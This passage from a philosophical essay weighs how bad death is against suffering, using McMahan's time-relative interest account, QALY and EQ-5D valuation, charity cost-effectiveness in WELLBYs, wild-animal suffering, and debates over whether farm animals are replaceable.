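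Painful treatment is a harder case for the account. In McMahan's version of Suffering Now with a fetus, the treatment it needs would cause a few weeks of moderate suffering, after which it would live for some neutral years and then many happy ones. He suspects that most people think a doctor should treat the fetus, but the account gives it little or no interest in that distant happiness. McMahan had earlier replied that a human life is so long and rich that it might outweigh the immediate suffering despite the discount.

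That depends on how the connection fades. With the formula used for the dog, extra decades add almost nothing. If the connection never fell below 5%, 70 good years at +1 a day would be worth at least 1,278 points, which would justify a lot of painful treatment. McMahan's reply therefore requires the connection to level off at some point, but the higher it levels off, the worse the death of a fetus becomes.

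McMahan wants that death to be a minor misfortune because this supports a permissive view of abortion. He believes that people begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between about 22 and 28 weeks after conception. On his view, an abortion before then has no victim, and even after that the fetus has only a very weak interest in living, which the woman's interests can outweigh. DeGrazia uses the account in a similar way. *Impairment Arguments, Interests, and Circularity* quotes his view that, even if a fetus that can't yet feel anything has an interest in staying alive, the interest is too weak to ground a right to life.

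If a fetus has so little stake in its future, it may be unclear why injuring it is wrong. McMahan's original answer, which resembles his reply about Tommy, is that an injured fetus usually grows into a person with strong interests, whereas an aborted fetus never develops them.

McMahan now thinks this fails in many cases. He imagines a woman who ignores advice to take folic acid during pregnancy and has a daughter with spina bifida. The condition shapes the daughter's whole life, including her work, her character and the people she loves. She may reasonably prefer this life to a healthier one in which she would have cared about different people and things. Her actual interests may then give her no reason to regret the injury, although her mother still seems to have acted wrongly. Tommy's case doesn't have this problem, since he would want to avoid months of agony whatever life he had led.

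None of this makes it acceptable to kill people who have little to lose. McMahan gives the example of a man who will spend his last day lying in bed. Killing him would be seriously wrong even if he had only a very weak interest in living until tomorrow, because it would fail to respect him as an autonomous person. *The Scourges* explains that McMahan doesn't use the time-relative interest account to measure how wrong it is to kill persons, because doing so would imply that some murders are less wrong than others.

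Newborns aren't autonomous persons, so this explanation doesn't obviously apply to them. Someone who thinks that killing a newborn is as wrong as killing an adult has to appeal to something else, such as the newborn's moral status as a human being. McMahan raises a similar issue for people who think a fetus's moral status makes killing it seriously wrong even though the fetus loses little by dying. They have to explain why an adult pig, which has a richer mental life and stronger connections to its future, doesn't have the same status.

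## Putting suffering and lost years on one scale

Health services have to weigh suffering against lost years even though philosophers disagree about how bad it is to die young. A hospital with a limited budget may have to choose between a drug that eases severe arthritis and one that gives cancer patients another year of life, and it needs a common unit to compare them. Health economists usually use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead.

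Suppose that with treatment, a seriously ill patient would live for one year at 0.3 and then ten years at 0.9. Her total would be (1 × 0.3) + (10 × 0.9) = 9.3 QALYs, compared with 0 if she died now. Even if the first year scored −0.5, she would have 8.5 QALYs, so treatment would still be much better than death.

This is the deprivation account with health in place of well-being, and it works like the calculation for the dog with the broken leg. It doesn't depend on how closely the patient is connected to her later self, or on whether she wants the ten years.

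### How answers become scores

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE prefers to measure adults' health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, according to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). Patients report how much difficulty they have in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five answers in each area, so it distinguishes 5⁵ = 3,125 states of health. A "value set" gives each state a score.

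To set these scores, researchers ask members of the public, not the patients, to imagine being in some of the states and value them, then use a statistical model to estimate scores for the rest. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) is based on interviews in 2023 with 1,200 adults, who each valued ten states.

The interviews use a method called the time trade-off. The interviewer asks someone to imagine living in a certain state of health for ten years and then dying, and to say how many years of full health would be just as good. If the answer is six, the state scores 6/10 = 0.6.

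This question can't produce a score below zero, because nobody can live for less than zero years. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes the solution of adding healthy years to both sides of the choice, a method it calls lead-time trade-off when the extra years come first. Suppose someone would rather die at once than spend ten years in a state. The interviewer offers her ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state, and asks how many healthy years alone would be equally good. If she says four, the ten bad years have cancelled out six healthy ones, so the state scores (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6.

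With ten extra years to trade, the lowest possible answer is zero, which gives a score of −1. A person who would give up a hundred healthy years to avoid ten years in a terrible state therefore gives that state the same score as a person who would give up only ten. The design of the interview limits how low a state can score, however bad people think it is.

The UK scores don't even go that low. The worst state scores −0.567, so a year in it cancels out only about seven months of full health. Mayerfeld and Vinding, who think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, would find this hard to believe. The limit would also rule out the −4 a day assumed for the dog's cast. If a good day counts as 1 and the worst day as −0.567, a month in the cast can't be worse than −17.

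Researchers may need some limit on how low scores can go if they want to average the answers. Otherwise, a single person who would refuse a day of agony for any number of healthy years would lower the average without limit. Schneider (2023), in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, questions both the averaging and the practice of scoring being dead as zero and states that people consider worse as negative.

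### States worse than being dead

The UK's older value set, based on interviews from the early 1990s, covers 243 states because its questionnaire has three answers in each area. More than a third of those states score below zero. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) presents a set for England based on the newer questionnaire, in which only 5.1% of the 3,125 states score below zero. NICE never adopted that set because reviewers had concerns about the data and the modeling.

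The new UK set falls between the two. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that the new set's scores have a mean of 0.322 and a variance of 0.084. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 13% of the states, or around 400, would be below zero. This estimate is rough, but the same method gives 33% for the older set, which is close to the true figure.

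Few people are in these states. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied the new UK scores to the answers of 7,169 adults in a 2017 health survey, and 1.2% scored below zero. With the England scores, only 0.7% did. The survey covered private households, so it missed people in care homes, whose health is often worse.

Some of these adults are therefore worse off than dead under one value set and better off than dead under the other. Neither score measures whether they want to live. A negative score means that other people, imagining themselves in the state described by those questionnaire answers, thought on average that they would be better off dead.

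The scores matter when a treatment would prolong someone's life. If a patient scores −0.1, five more years count as −0.5 QALYs, so saving her counts as a loss. Plant, McGuire and Dupret, in *The elephant in the bednet* (2022), find it unsettling that this would hold even if she wanted to go on living and the treatment cost nothing. Schneider titles one of his chapters "The QALY is ableist".

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which researchers use to measure the global burden of disease, avoids this result by treating death as the worst possible state. But this implies that even a life of constant torture would be worth prolonging. Plant and colleagues think the DALY therefore favors extending lives over improving them.

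*Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organization, explains that states worse than dead need negative scores only because being dead is fixed at 0. For many decisions, this anchor makes no difference. If a drug raises a patient from 0.2 to 0.5 for ten years without affecting how long she lives, the gain is 3 QALYs wherever zero is set. But if the drug also gives her an extra year, someone has to decide how much better that year is than no year at all, which requires a scale that includes death.

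### When the scores change

NICE began using the new UK scores for adult treatments on 27 August 2026. The new scores change how much suffering counts relative to death, even though the illnesses themselves are the same. Most health states now have higher scores, and the scores are closer together.

Suppose a drug for a skin disease costs £30,000 and, under the old scoring, raises a patient's score from 0.4 to 0.7 for ten years. That is a gain of 3 QALYs, at £10,000 each. If the new scoring rates the same two health states at 0.55 and 0.75, the gain is 2 QALYs, at £15,000 each. A cancer drug with the same price gives a patient one more year of life. If the new scoring raises the score for that year from 0.5 to 0.6, the cost per QALY falls from £60,000 to £50,000.

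Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions. For cancer drugs, the cost of an extra QALY fell by a median of 12%. For drugs that treat other conditions without prolonging life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis, it rose by a median of 59%. The results for other life-prolonging drugs were mixed.

The change came from asking the public what they would choose for themselves. When asked instead what the health service should do for people near the end of life, many would rather improve patients' remaining time than extend it, according to the Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. These answers are compatible, since a person can want another year for herself and still think public money would do more good elsewhere. So neither set of answers is enough on its own to decide how a health service should weigh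 suffering against death.

### Asking people who are ill

Most people in time trade-off interviews are imagining states they have never been in. In 2016, Emily Rubin and colleagues published a survey of 180 hospital patients aged 60 or older with serious illnesses, such as advanced cancer or heart failure. The patients compared various conditions with death, and about two-thirds rated being incontinent, depending on a breathing machine or being unable to get out of bed as equal to or worse than death.

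None of these conditions has to involve much pain. The patients may have been thinking about dignity or burdening their families, and those worries have no obvious counterpart in a dog. Most were also imagining the conditions rather than living with them, although they had more reason than healthy people to think about them.

People often judge such conditions less harshly once they are in them. Terri Fried and colleagues interviewed more than 200 older people with advanced illnesses repeatedly over up to two years. Those who became less able to look after themselves became more likely to say that living with a disability would be acceptable.

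For a 2011 study, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralyzed. Of 65 respondents, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only a few wanted euthanasia. The unhappiest people may have been less likely to answer, or may already have died after refusing treatment, so the true share of unhappy people could be higher.

These findings are a reason to doubt healthy people's predictions about disability. They are less relevant to severe pain, which may be harder to get used to. People may also adapt by lowering their expectations, which would make a patient's later judgment no more reliable than her earlier one. But in deciding whether to keep her alive, it would be strange to overrule her present wish to live because she once expected to feel differently.

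### Bednets or therapy

In their report for the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much they improve people's well-being, Plant and colleagues compare three charities. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out insecticide-treated bednets, which do good mostly by preventing young children from dying. StrongMinds provides group therapy for depression. GiveDirectly gives cash to poor families. At the time, about $4,500 spent on nets could be expected to save one child's life, while the same money would pay for four and a half cash transfers of $1,000.

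Plant and colleagues measure the benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a rise of one point for one year on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale. A woman whose score rises from 5 to 6 for two years gains two WELLBYs.

To value a child's life on this scale, researchers have to choose a theory of death. On the deprivation account, a five-year-old who would have lived for another 65 years loses all 65. On the Epicurean view, she loses nothing. On the time-relative interest account, researchers multiply the 65 years by a fraction that rises with age at death and reaches 1 when a person's connection to her future is complete. If they assume this happens at age 5, the five-year-old loses the equivalent of 65 years. Her loss falls to 21 years if they assume age 15, and to 12 if they assume age 25.

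This is simpler than a connection that fades with time, as in the example of the dog. The discount depends only on the child's age at death, so a year in her distant future counts as much as next year. Whoever does the calculation chooses between ages 5 and 25, and that choice changes the value of saving the child by a factor of about five.

Plant and colleagues estimated that $1,000 spent on therapy produces about 77 WELLBYs and $1,000 given as cash about 9. The result for bednets depends on which theory of the badness of death one accepts.

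| View of death | WELLBYs from $1,000 of bednets | Compared with therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation account | 90 | 1.2 times as much |
| Time-relative interests, full connection at 5 | 56 | 0.7 times as much |
| Time-relative interests, full connection at 25 | 41 | 0.5 times as much |
| Epicurean view | 6 | 0.08 times as much |

Bednets are worth something even to an Epicurean because they also spare people illness.

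The first three figures for bednets are the highest possible, because they assume that any life above 0 out of 10 is worth living. Plant and colleagues call the level at which life is neither good nor bad the neutral point, and they consider every value from 0 to 5. Suppose a child would live for 60 years at a satisfaction level of 4.5. Saving her adds 270 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, and 150 if it is 2. If it is 5, saving her reduces the total by 30, so it would have been better to let her die.

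Few people would accept that last result, but the life satisfaction scale doesn't rule it out. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are, but not which score would mean that life was no better than nothing. The QALY is at least based on questions about dying, though the answers are hard to trust. In the original estimates, bednets beat therapy only on the deprivation account with a neutral point below 1.

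The charity evaluator GiveWell instead surveyed its staff, its donors and people in poor countries, and combined their answers into "moral weights" for deaths at different ages. Saving a child between 5 and 9, for example, counts as much as doubling one person's consumption for 134 years. Plant and colleagues object that GiveWell doesn't explain why anyone should choose one weight over another. Using a survey avoids the need to choose a theory of death, but respondents may be relying on different theories.

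GiveWell also disputed the figures for therapy. In 2023 it estimated that StrongMinds was about twice as cost-effective as cash, whereas the Happier Lives Institute had estimated about eight times. Later that year, the institute lowered its estimate to just under four times.

These corrections matter as much as the choice of philosophical account. If cash still produces 9 WELLBYs, therapy produces four times as much, or about 36. With the neutral point at 0, that is less than bednets produce on the deprivation account or on either version of the time-relative interest account. Only the Epicurean view would still clearly favor therapy. Someone who chose therapy in 2022 because she accepted McMahan's account might have to change her mind about therapy without giving up the account.

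Official statistics depend on the same choice. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each cause, used to treat death at age 10 as the worst, which fits the time-relative interest account. From 2010 it treated infant deaths as worse than death at 10. This fits the deprivation account, except that the study still counted stillbirths as no loss, even when the death came just before birth.

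### Pain and the risk of death

Animals can't answer time trade-off questions, so people must answer for them. In *A Note on Comparing Death and Pain*, the philosopher Adam Morton suggests doing this with pain as a common measure. He assumes that a given amount of pain is equally bad whoever feels it, but that the amount of pain as bad as death differs between species.

Morton takes the second assumption from Michael Tooley, who argued that torturing a kitten is worse than killing it painlessly, while killing an adult human is worse than torturing one. Morton replaces this contrast with a scale, since if a person is tortured enough, it is no longer clear that killing her would have been worse. He expects the level of pain that is as bad as death to be lowest for a mouse, higher for a cat, higher still for an elephant and highest for a human.

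Because any pain can be compared with a small enough risk of death, each species has a trade-off function, which gives the probability of death that is as bad as a given pain. Morton's procedure has five steps:

1. Imagine a range of painful situations that would be about equally painful for you and for the animal.
2. Rank how bad they are by considering gambles. If you are indifferent between one pain for certain and a 50% chance of each of two others, its badness is halfway between theirs.
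3. Decide how much pain would be as bad as death for you, and how much would make you choose euthanasia for the animal.
4. Check these judgments against each other and revise them until they are consistent.
5. Use pain to compare the two deaths.

For example, you might think that a certain pain is as bad for you as a 50% chance of death, and as bad for an animal as an 80% chance of death. You should then be indifferent between a 50% risk of death to yourself and an 80% risk to the animal.

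Morton illustrates the method with graphs on which an elephant's extreme pain is as bad as an 80% chance of its death, and an elephant's certain death is as bad as a 90% chance of a human's. He says the graph comparing species is based on crude intuition, which facts should eventually replace. He thinks the method is better for checking whether people's judgments are consistent than for producing those judgments.

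That is a sensible use for it. Someone who accepts Suffering Is Worse for cows, for instance, must equate a cow's death with a very low level of pain. If she also thinks a vet should perform painful surgery to save a cow's life, step 4 will expose the conflict.

The comparison between species depends heavily on the first assumption, which McMahan doubts. If an elephant's pain mattered half as much, the same judgments would make its death matter half as much too. The curves also show a pain's intensity but not its duration, and they give each species one value for death, though a puppy has more to lose than an old dog. Morton recognizes that people may want to distinguish between different lives. A more complete function would need at least the duration of the pain and the number of good years left.

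### Hours in pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research organization that studies farm animals, tries to measure duration more carefully. Its researchers list the injuries, diseases and deprivations that an animal is likely to experience, estimate how long each lasts, and divide that time among four levels of pain. An animal can ignore annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain interferes with its normal behavior, disabling pain stops it from doing most things, and excruciating pain is more than it could normally tolerate even briefly.

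The researchers estimated that moving a laying hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free aviary prevents at least 275 hours of disabling pain and about 2,300 hours of hurtful pain over its laying life. They took the durations partly from veterinary studies and judged the levels of pain from evidence such as the birds' behavior and responses to painkillers.

The estimates keep the four levels separate, so readers can apply their own weights. If an hour of disabling pain is ten times as bad as an hour of hurtful pain, the disabling pain prevented slightly outweighs the hurtful pain prevented (2,750 compared with 2,300). If it is only five times as bad, the hurtful pain prevented outweighs the disabling pain.

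Weighing a hen's hours in pain against its death requires some measure of what it would enjoy if it lived. Counted alone, hours in pain make any early, painless death look like an improvement, because a dead hen has no more of them. If slower-growing chickens live two weeks longer before slaughter, the extra time can only add to their total hours in pain, even if they spend most of it contentedly. Hours in pain are most useful for comparing ways of keeping animals that live about equally long.

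### A death in the wild

In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2009), Brian Tomasik says he would give up several years of his life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. He concludes that most wild animals probably suffer more than they enjoy, except perhaps those that live for more than about three years. This assumes that their lives are good until they begin to die, which he doubts because they are often cold, hungry, ill or afraid.

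One of his examples is a zebra that takes five or six minutes to suffocate in a lion's jaws. If "several years" means three, each of the six minutes would be as bad as 262,800 ordinary minutes are good. On the UK's QALY scale, six minutes in the worst state cancel out less than three and a half minutes of full health. The questionnaire's designers didn't have such deaths in mind, but the gap between three years and three minutes shows how little agreement there is about the worst pain.

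*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, considers a zebra that lives for 25 years before a lion catches it and takes six minutes to die. For those six minutes to outweigh the zebra's life, each would have to be 2,190,000 times as bad as an average minute was good, which the paper calls hard to believe. It makes the same point about an animal that lives for 1.15 years and takes an hour to die, where the last hour would have to be 10,000 times as bad as an average hour was good.

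The zebra is a poor example for either side, since three years of Tomasik's life wouldn't outweigh 25 good years of the zebra's. The second animal is a better test. If an hour of dying is as bad as three years are good, each minute of dying counts as much as 26,280 good minutes, which is more than enough to outweigh the animal's life. Someone who would refuse an hour of being eaten alive in return for 14 more months of life has accepted a ratio of about 10,000, even if that number sounds absurd on its own.

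The reply also objects to judging how well an animal's life goes by asking whether a person would want to live it. Someone may not want to be a rock star, but this doesn't mean rock stars are miserable. This is a fair criticism of Tomasik's remark that he would rather not exist than live as an insect. It applies less clearly to his choice about pain, since he is comparing a painful death with years of his own life. Still, a person would understand that she was dying, which might make a painful death worse for her than for a zebra, so Tomasik's trade may exaggerate how bad the zebra's death is relative to its life. She would also be giving up human years, which may contain more than an animal's do, so the trade may instead understate how bad the zebra's death is.

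His answer also comes from imagination. The students in the cold-water experiment paid little attention to how long their pain had lasted, even though they had just felt it, so it is hard to be confident that anyone imagining being eaten alive would give the right weight to six minutes of it.

Tomasik responded that there is no objective fact about how intense an experience is or how to compare pleasure with pain. People have to choose a measure, which he regards as a moral choice. His critic answered that Tomasik had given up his original claim, because if there is no fact about how pain compares with pleasure, it can't be a fact that animals experience more pain than pleasure.

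Tomasik can still say that nature contains more suffering than happiness by the measure he thinks people should use, but then other people need a reason to use it. Another case from the discussion is a person who wouldn't accept one second of torture for any amount of happiness. If her welfare during that second were recorded as minus infinity, it would outweigh everything else. A lower limit on welfare would prevent this, but whoever set it would largely be deciding how much suffering counts, as the designers of the time trade-off did when they gave people ten extra years to trade.

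## Whether a new life can make up for a killing

When Tomasik compares happiness and suffering in nature, he adds up good and bad moments without regard to which animals have them. If that is the right way to count, it shouldn't matter whether a happy year belongs to an animal already alive or to a new one.

Suppose a hen can live for ten good years at +1 a day. A farmer could keep one hen for all ten years, for a total of 3,650 points. Or he could painlessly kill the hen and replace it with a new one every year. Ten hens would each live for one good year, and the total would still be 3,650.

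Replaceability is the claim that creating a being can make up for painlessly killing another, if the new one is equally well off. In this example, killing the first hen takes away nine good years, and the nine hens that follow it live nine good years in total. The idea dates back to at least 1896, when the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon" (quoted in Singer 2011, *Taking Life*).

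Whether a utilitarian has to agree depends on whose welfare counts. On what Singer calls the total view, people should produce as much welfare as possible, even by creating new beings to enjoy it. On the prior existence view, they should consider only those who exist already or will exist whatever they decide. On this view, the farmer deciding whether to kill the first hen should count the 3,285 points it would lose but not the happiness of the hens that would replace it.

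On the deprivation account, each of the ten hens loses 3,285 points by dying at a year old. Together they lose 32,850, nine times the welfare they enjoyed. A defender of the total view can accept this and reply that the farmer couldn't have prevented all these losses, because the other nine hens would never have existed if he had spared the first.

Singer points out that the argument can't justify factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden to them than a benefit. It also has implications that most meat eaters don't want. If creating happy beings is good, it might be best to replace nearly all humans with a much larger number of happy mice. Someone who prefers happy people to happy mice has a reason to give up meat, because most farmland can feed more people with plants than with meat.

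The argument should also apply to humans with similar minds. Singer imagines parents who have a clone made of each child, genetically altered so that it never develops beyond the mental level of an infant. The clones live happily until doctors painlessly kill them for their organs, and the proceeds pay for new clones. Few people would accept this practice, even though the clones would never have existed without it.

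### Why a new life wouldn't make up for pain

Suppose the farmer breaks a hen's leg for fun, which causes it 120 points of suffering, and then raises an extra hen that enjoys 120 good days. Total welfare is the same as if he had done neither. Hardly anyone would think the second hen's happiness makes up for what he did to the first. If a new animal can't make up for pain, it is hard to see why it should make up for a death.

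A hedonist who accepts the total view has no answer, because she sees both cases only as welfare lost in one place and gained in another. She can add, as *The Separateness of Persons Objection* does, that a benefit to one being may outweigh a harm to another without cancelling it. The broken leg is then still regrettable for the first hen's sake, but the same is true of nine lost years. Giving suffering extra weight doesn't help much either. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the farmer has to provide 1,200 good days instead of 120.

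An Epicurean can say that pain harms the hen but a painless death doesn't. Belshaw can say something similar, since he thinks death isn't bad for hens in a way that matters. But if the hen loses nothing that matters by dying, the farmer doesn't need to make up for its death by replacing it.

Singer offers a better answer based on preferences. A hen with a broken leg wants the pain to stop, and a new hen does nothing to satisfy that desire. A sleeping hen with no wishes about tomorrow has no desire that death would frustrate. It loses only future pleasure, which another hen could have instead. Singer adds that if such an animal wakes up unaware that it existed before, falling asleep and waking up is no different, from its own perspective, from being killed and replaced.

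This explains the difference between pain and death, but only for animals that live entirely in the present. One objection, in a comment published with Singer's essay, is that chickens gather material for nests and choose their company, so they have desires that take time to satisfy. Bradley's cow, which died on its way to the grass, also had such a desire. The argument may therefore excuse killing a hen while it sleeps, but not while it is walking to its feeder.

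McMahan's time-relative interest account explains why it might take little to make up for a hen's death, but not why new happiness can't make up for pain. If the hen's psychological connection to its future fades at the fastest rate in the dog's table (τ = 100 days), its interest in nine more good years is worth about 100 points, while a month of pain from a broken leg, totaling −120 points, still counts for about −104. If a new hen's happiness also gets only a tenth of its usual weight, because no existing hen has an interest in it, nine good years for the new hen count for about 330 points. That is more than enough to make up for either the killing or the broken leg.

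A person can also avoid the problem by denying that a new life makes up for either one. The prior existence view implies this, as do theories on which animals have rights. But someone who holds these views can't justify the farmer's yearly killings by pointing to the hens that come next.

### Singer's exemption for self-aware beings

Singer doesn't think people are replaceable. Killing a self-aware being frustrates her desires about the future, and he concluded that the birth of someone else isn't enough to make up for this.

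The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a preference utilitarian still wants to maximize the satisfaction of preferences. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked why new preferences can't outweigh it too. A killer could create a new person who wants to live just as much and is just as likely to get what she wants.

Singer replied that creating a desire and then satisfying it isn't generally an achievement. We don't make people thirsty, for example, so that we can give them water. He compared a new desire to a debit in a ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debit. On this "debit view", creating a person whose desires will all be satisfied adds nothing to the balance, so it can't make up for frustrating someone else's desire to live.

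But nobody satisfies every desire, so on this view even the happiest child's life would count as slightly negative, and it would be wrong to have her. To avoid this conclusion, Singer added a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, such as pleasure and perhaps love or knowledge. With this addition, a world of happy people, or even of happy sheep, is better than a world with no sentient life.

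McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that this addition undermines the exemption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child's frustrated desires would count as −5 and her happiness as +500, and that killing an adult counts as −2,000, mostly because the adult wants to live. If happiness can outweigh frustrated desires, it is all right to have the child, but five such children, at a net +495 each, would also make up for killing the adult. If happiness can never outweigh frustrated desires, new children cannot make up for the killing, but it is wrong to have the child.

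McMahan also rejects the debit view itself. He argues that we begin life with no desires, and if satisfying a desire only brought us back to zero, satisfying desires could never make anyone's life good. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things one wants is an essential part of happiness.

In a response to critics (National Humanities Center, 2011), Singer conceded that credits can outweigh debits, but said he had meant only that a new being with an equally good life isn't enough to make up for a killing. This rules out replacing people one for one, but not replacing one person with several.

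Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism for hedonism, on which a desire to live has no special weight. If death is bad only because it prevents pleasure, a new person who enjoys just as much could apparently make up for a killing. Hedonists can object that killing people causes grief and makes others afraid, but that objection doesn't apply to killing a hermit in secret. According to McMahan, Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek discussed replaceability from a hedonist perspective in a 2014 book, but only briefly and without reaching a conclusion.

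McMahan thinks the change makes less difference than it seems to. A hedonist who accepts the prior existence view can deny that anyone is replaceable, while a preference utilitarian who counts the satisfactions of possible people can't. Replaceability depends on whether a theory counts benefits to those whose existence the choice determines, not on whether it measures benefits in pleasures or satisfied desires.

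### Whether existence is a benefit

Tatjana Višak argues that a benefit has to go to someone who would exist whatever we chose. If the farmer hadn't bred the new hen, it wouldn't have been worse off, because it wouldn't have existed. On her view, its happiness therefore can't make up for what the first hen loses. Višak thinks utilitarians can reject replaceability by requiring a better outcome to be better for someone, according to Sebo's *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, a review of a 2015 book that Višak edited with Robert Garner.

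An example from Parfit, which Singer uses, is a problem for simple versions of this requirement. A pregnant woman learns that her child will have a serious disability unless she takes a harmless pill, but she doesn't take it. Another woman learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same disability, but she doesn't wait. Both seem to have acted wrongly. But the second woman's child can't complain, because if his mother had waited, she would have had a different child. To explain what she did wrong, it seems we have to consider the better life that other child would have had.

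McMahan accepts this but denies that it supports replaceability. The second woman will have one child whether or not she waits, whereas a farmer who replaces a hen creates an additional animal. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 with creating someone who will live to 60. Each choice adds 60 years of life, but it is hard to believe the reasons for them are equally strong.

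Višak's own, more complicated version of the requirement matches individuals in one possible outcome with counterparts in another, who needn't be the same individuals. This could allow Višak to compare the second woman's child with the healthier child the woman might have had. The simpler prior existence view has a further problem with miserable lives. It counts only those who exist independently of a choice, so it implies that the suffering of a chick that would live in constant agony is no reason not to hatch it. McMahan considers this one of the main reasons to reject the view.

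Shelly Kagan argues in the same book that utilitarians should accept the total view, and therefore accept that animals with no interests in their future are replaceable. According to Sebo, Kagan thinks the total view is more plausible overall than its rivals, even with this implication. The total view avoids the problem of the miserable chick because it counts the pleasure and pain of possible beings equally. But for the same reason, Kagan has trouble explaining why a new hen's pleasure can't make up for an existing hen's broken leg. He also thinks preference utilitarians can accept replaceability for such animals without accepting it for persons. Hart had denied that they could.

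Another objection to replaceability, made in *Against Animal Replaceability*, is that a new animal's life can make up for a killing only if it is a consequence of that killing. Killing a hen doesn't produce a chick. The farmer has to do something else afterwards, and the paper denies that the result of a series of acts is a consequence of any one of them. But a vet who cuts open a dog's leg helps the dog only by then mending the bone, and the mended bone surely helps to justify the cut. The objection needs a way to allow for surgery without also allowing for replacement.

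### Killing an animal one has created

Many defenders of humane farming care less about total welfare than about what the animals owe the farmer. They argue that the animals would never have had any good years if he hadn't wanted to sell their meat. In *Eating Animals the Nice Way*, McMahan (2008) agrees that a pleasant life on a farm can be good for an animal. He denies only that it is better for the animal than never existing, since there is nobody for whom never existing could be worse.

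McMahan argues that none of this gives the farmer permission to kill. Parents also give their children everything that killing them would take away. He imagines a society that creates extra people on the condition that doctors will painlessly kill them at 50 for their organs. These people would have lives well worth living and would never have existed without the scheme, but killing them would clearly be wrong.

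Persons may have rights that hens lack, so McMahan considers the animals' interests separately. An animal has no interest in being created before it exists, but by the time the farmer wants to kill it, it has an interest in staying alive. McMahan asks whether other interests outweigh that one. His example in *Eating meat* is a year-old pig that could either be killed to provide 100 meals or live contentedly for another five years. He finds it implausible that 100 brief increases in pleasure could matter more than everything the pig would enjoy in that time.

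The conclusion holds even with a steep discount. At τ = 100 days, the pig's interest in the five years is worth about 100 good days. The meals would outweigh it only if the extra pleasure of eating pork instead of beans were worth more to each diner than a good day is to the pig.

McMahan argues that the benefits of having bred the pig don't justify killing it later, even if a farmer could defend the practice of breeding and killing, judged as a whole, as good for the pig. He compares the killing to carrying out a nuclear threat. It might be permissible to threaten an enemy with annihilation to prevent an attack. But if the enemy attacks anyway, carrying out the threat would serve no purpose and would be wrong, even though it was part of a justifiable policy.

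The farmer also can't argue that the pig would starve if he released it. McMahan thinks that anyone who creates a dependent animal for his own purposes takes on a duty to look after it.

But suppose farmers could breed animals with a gene that makes them die painlessly at the age when their meat tastes best. Nobody would kill these animals, and they would lose no years they could have had, so McMahan's argument does not rule this out. He finds it hard to say what would be wrong with it. On the total view, it is no better than killing ordinary animals at the same age, since the animals enjoy equally long and happy lives. He is uneasy about it because creating people with a gene that kills them at 50 seems wrong, though he isn't sure why.

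### Killing that is wrong apart from the harm

R. M. Hare and Gary Varner tried to reconcile replaceability with respect for animals. They distinguished everyday moral thinking, which follows simple rules, from the critical thinking used to choose those rules. A farmer could then treat his animals with respect from day to day while regarding them as replaceable. Delon argues that a person can't keep the two attitudes separate. It seems difficult to respect a cow as an individual while believing that any equally happy cow could replace it without loss.

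Tom Regan rejected the idea that a new life can make up for a killing. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that many animals are "subjects of a life", with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of their own. He was most confident about mammals at least a year old. He thought all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, regardless of how happy they are or how useful they are to others. On his view, a farmer who kills a contented cow and buys a happier one treats the first cow only as a container for happiness. Regan held that this is wrong even if total happiness rises, and that hurting one cow for the sake of another would be equally wrong.

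Regan also thought that death harms animals by depriving them of future satisfactions (Naconecy, 2018, *What Is Morally Wrong with Killing Animals*). But he didn't think the harm was always equal, as his best-known example shows.

Regan imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. All will drown unless one goes overboard. He thought the people should throw the dog overboard, because the dog would lose less by dying than any of them would. He added that this would still be right if they had to sacrifice a million dogs.

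Suppose a person would lose 10,000 points by drowning and each dog would lose 1,825. Six dogs would lose 10,950 together, so a utilitarian would save six dogs rather than one person. Regan instead compared what each individual would lose and tried to spare whoever would lose the most. He would save the person however many dogs there were, because no single dog would lose as much.

Many critics have found this hard to reconcile with equal inherent value. Regan could say that equal value requires people to consider everyone's losses fairly, even when some losses are larger than others. A more serious difficulty is that if one of the passengers had only a day to live, the dog would lose more by drowning, so it seems that the passenger should go overboard.

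People who reject that result need a reason to protect the passenger that doesn't depend on how much she would lose. McMahan's account of killing provides one. *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, by Kahane and Caviola, describes the account as dividing morality in two. Persons are autonomous and rational, so others owe them respect and may not kill them for the greater good. The treatment of beings who aren't persons depends on their interests. Respect for persons is why McMahan thinks it would be seriously wrong to kill a man on the last day of his life.

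McMahan supports the division with a case about transplants. Virtually nobody thinks that surgeons may kill one five-year-old to save two others, but McMahan thinks most people would let them painlessly kill a chimpanzee to save two children. In 2008 he concluded that animals don't have the rights that persons have, and doubted that they could have weaker versions. By 2025 he was describing the rules against harming and killing as stronger for victims with higher moral status.

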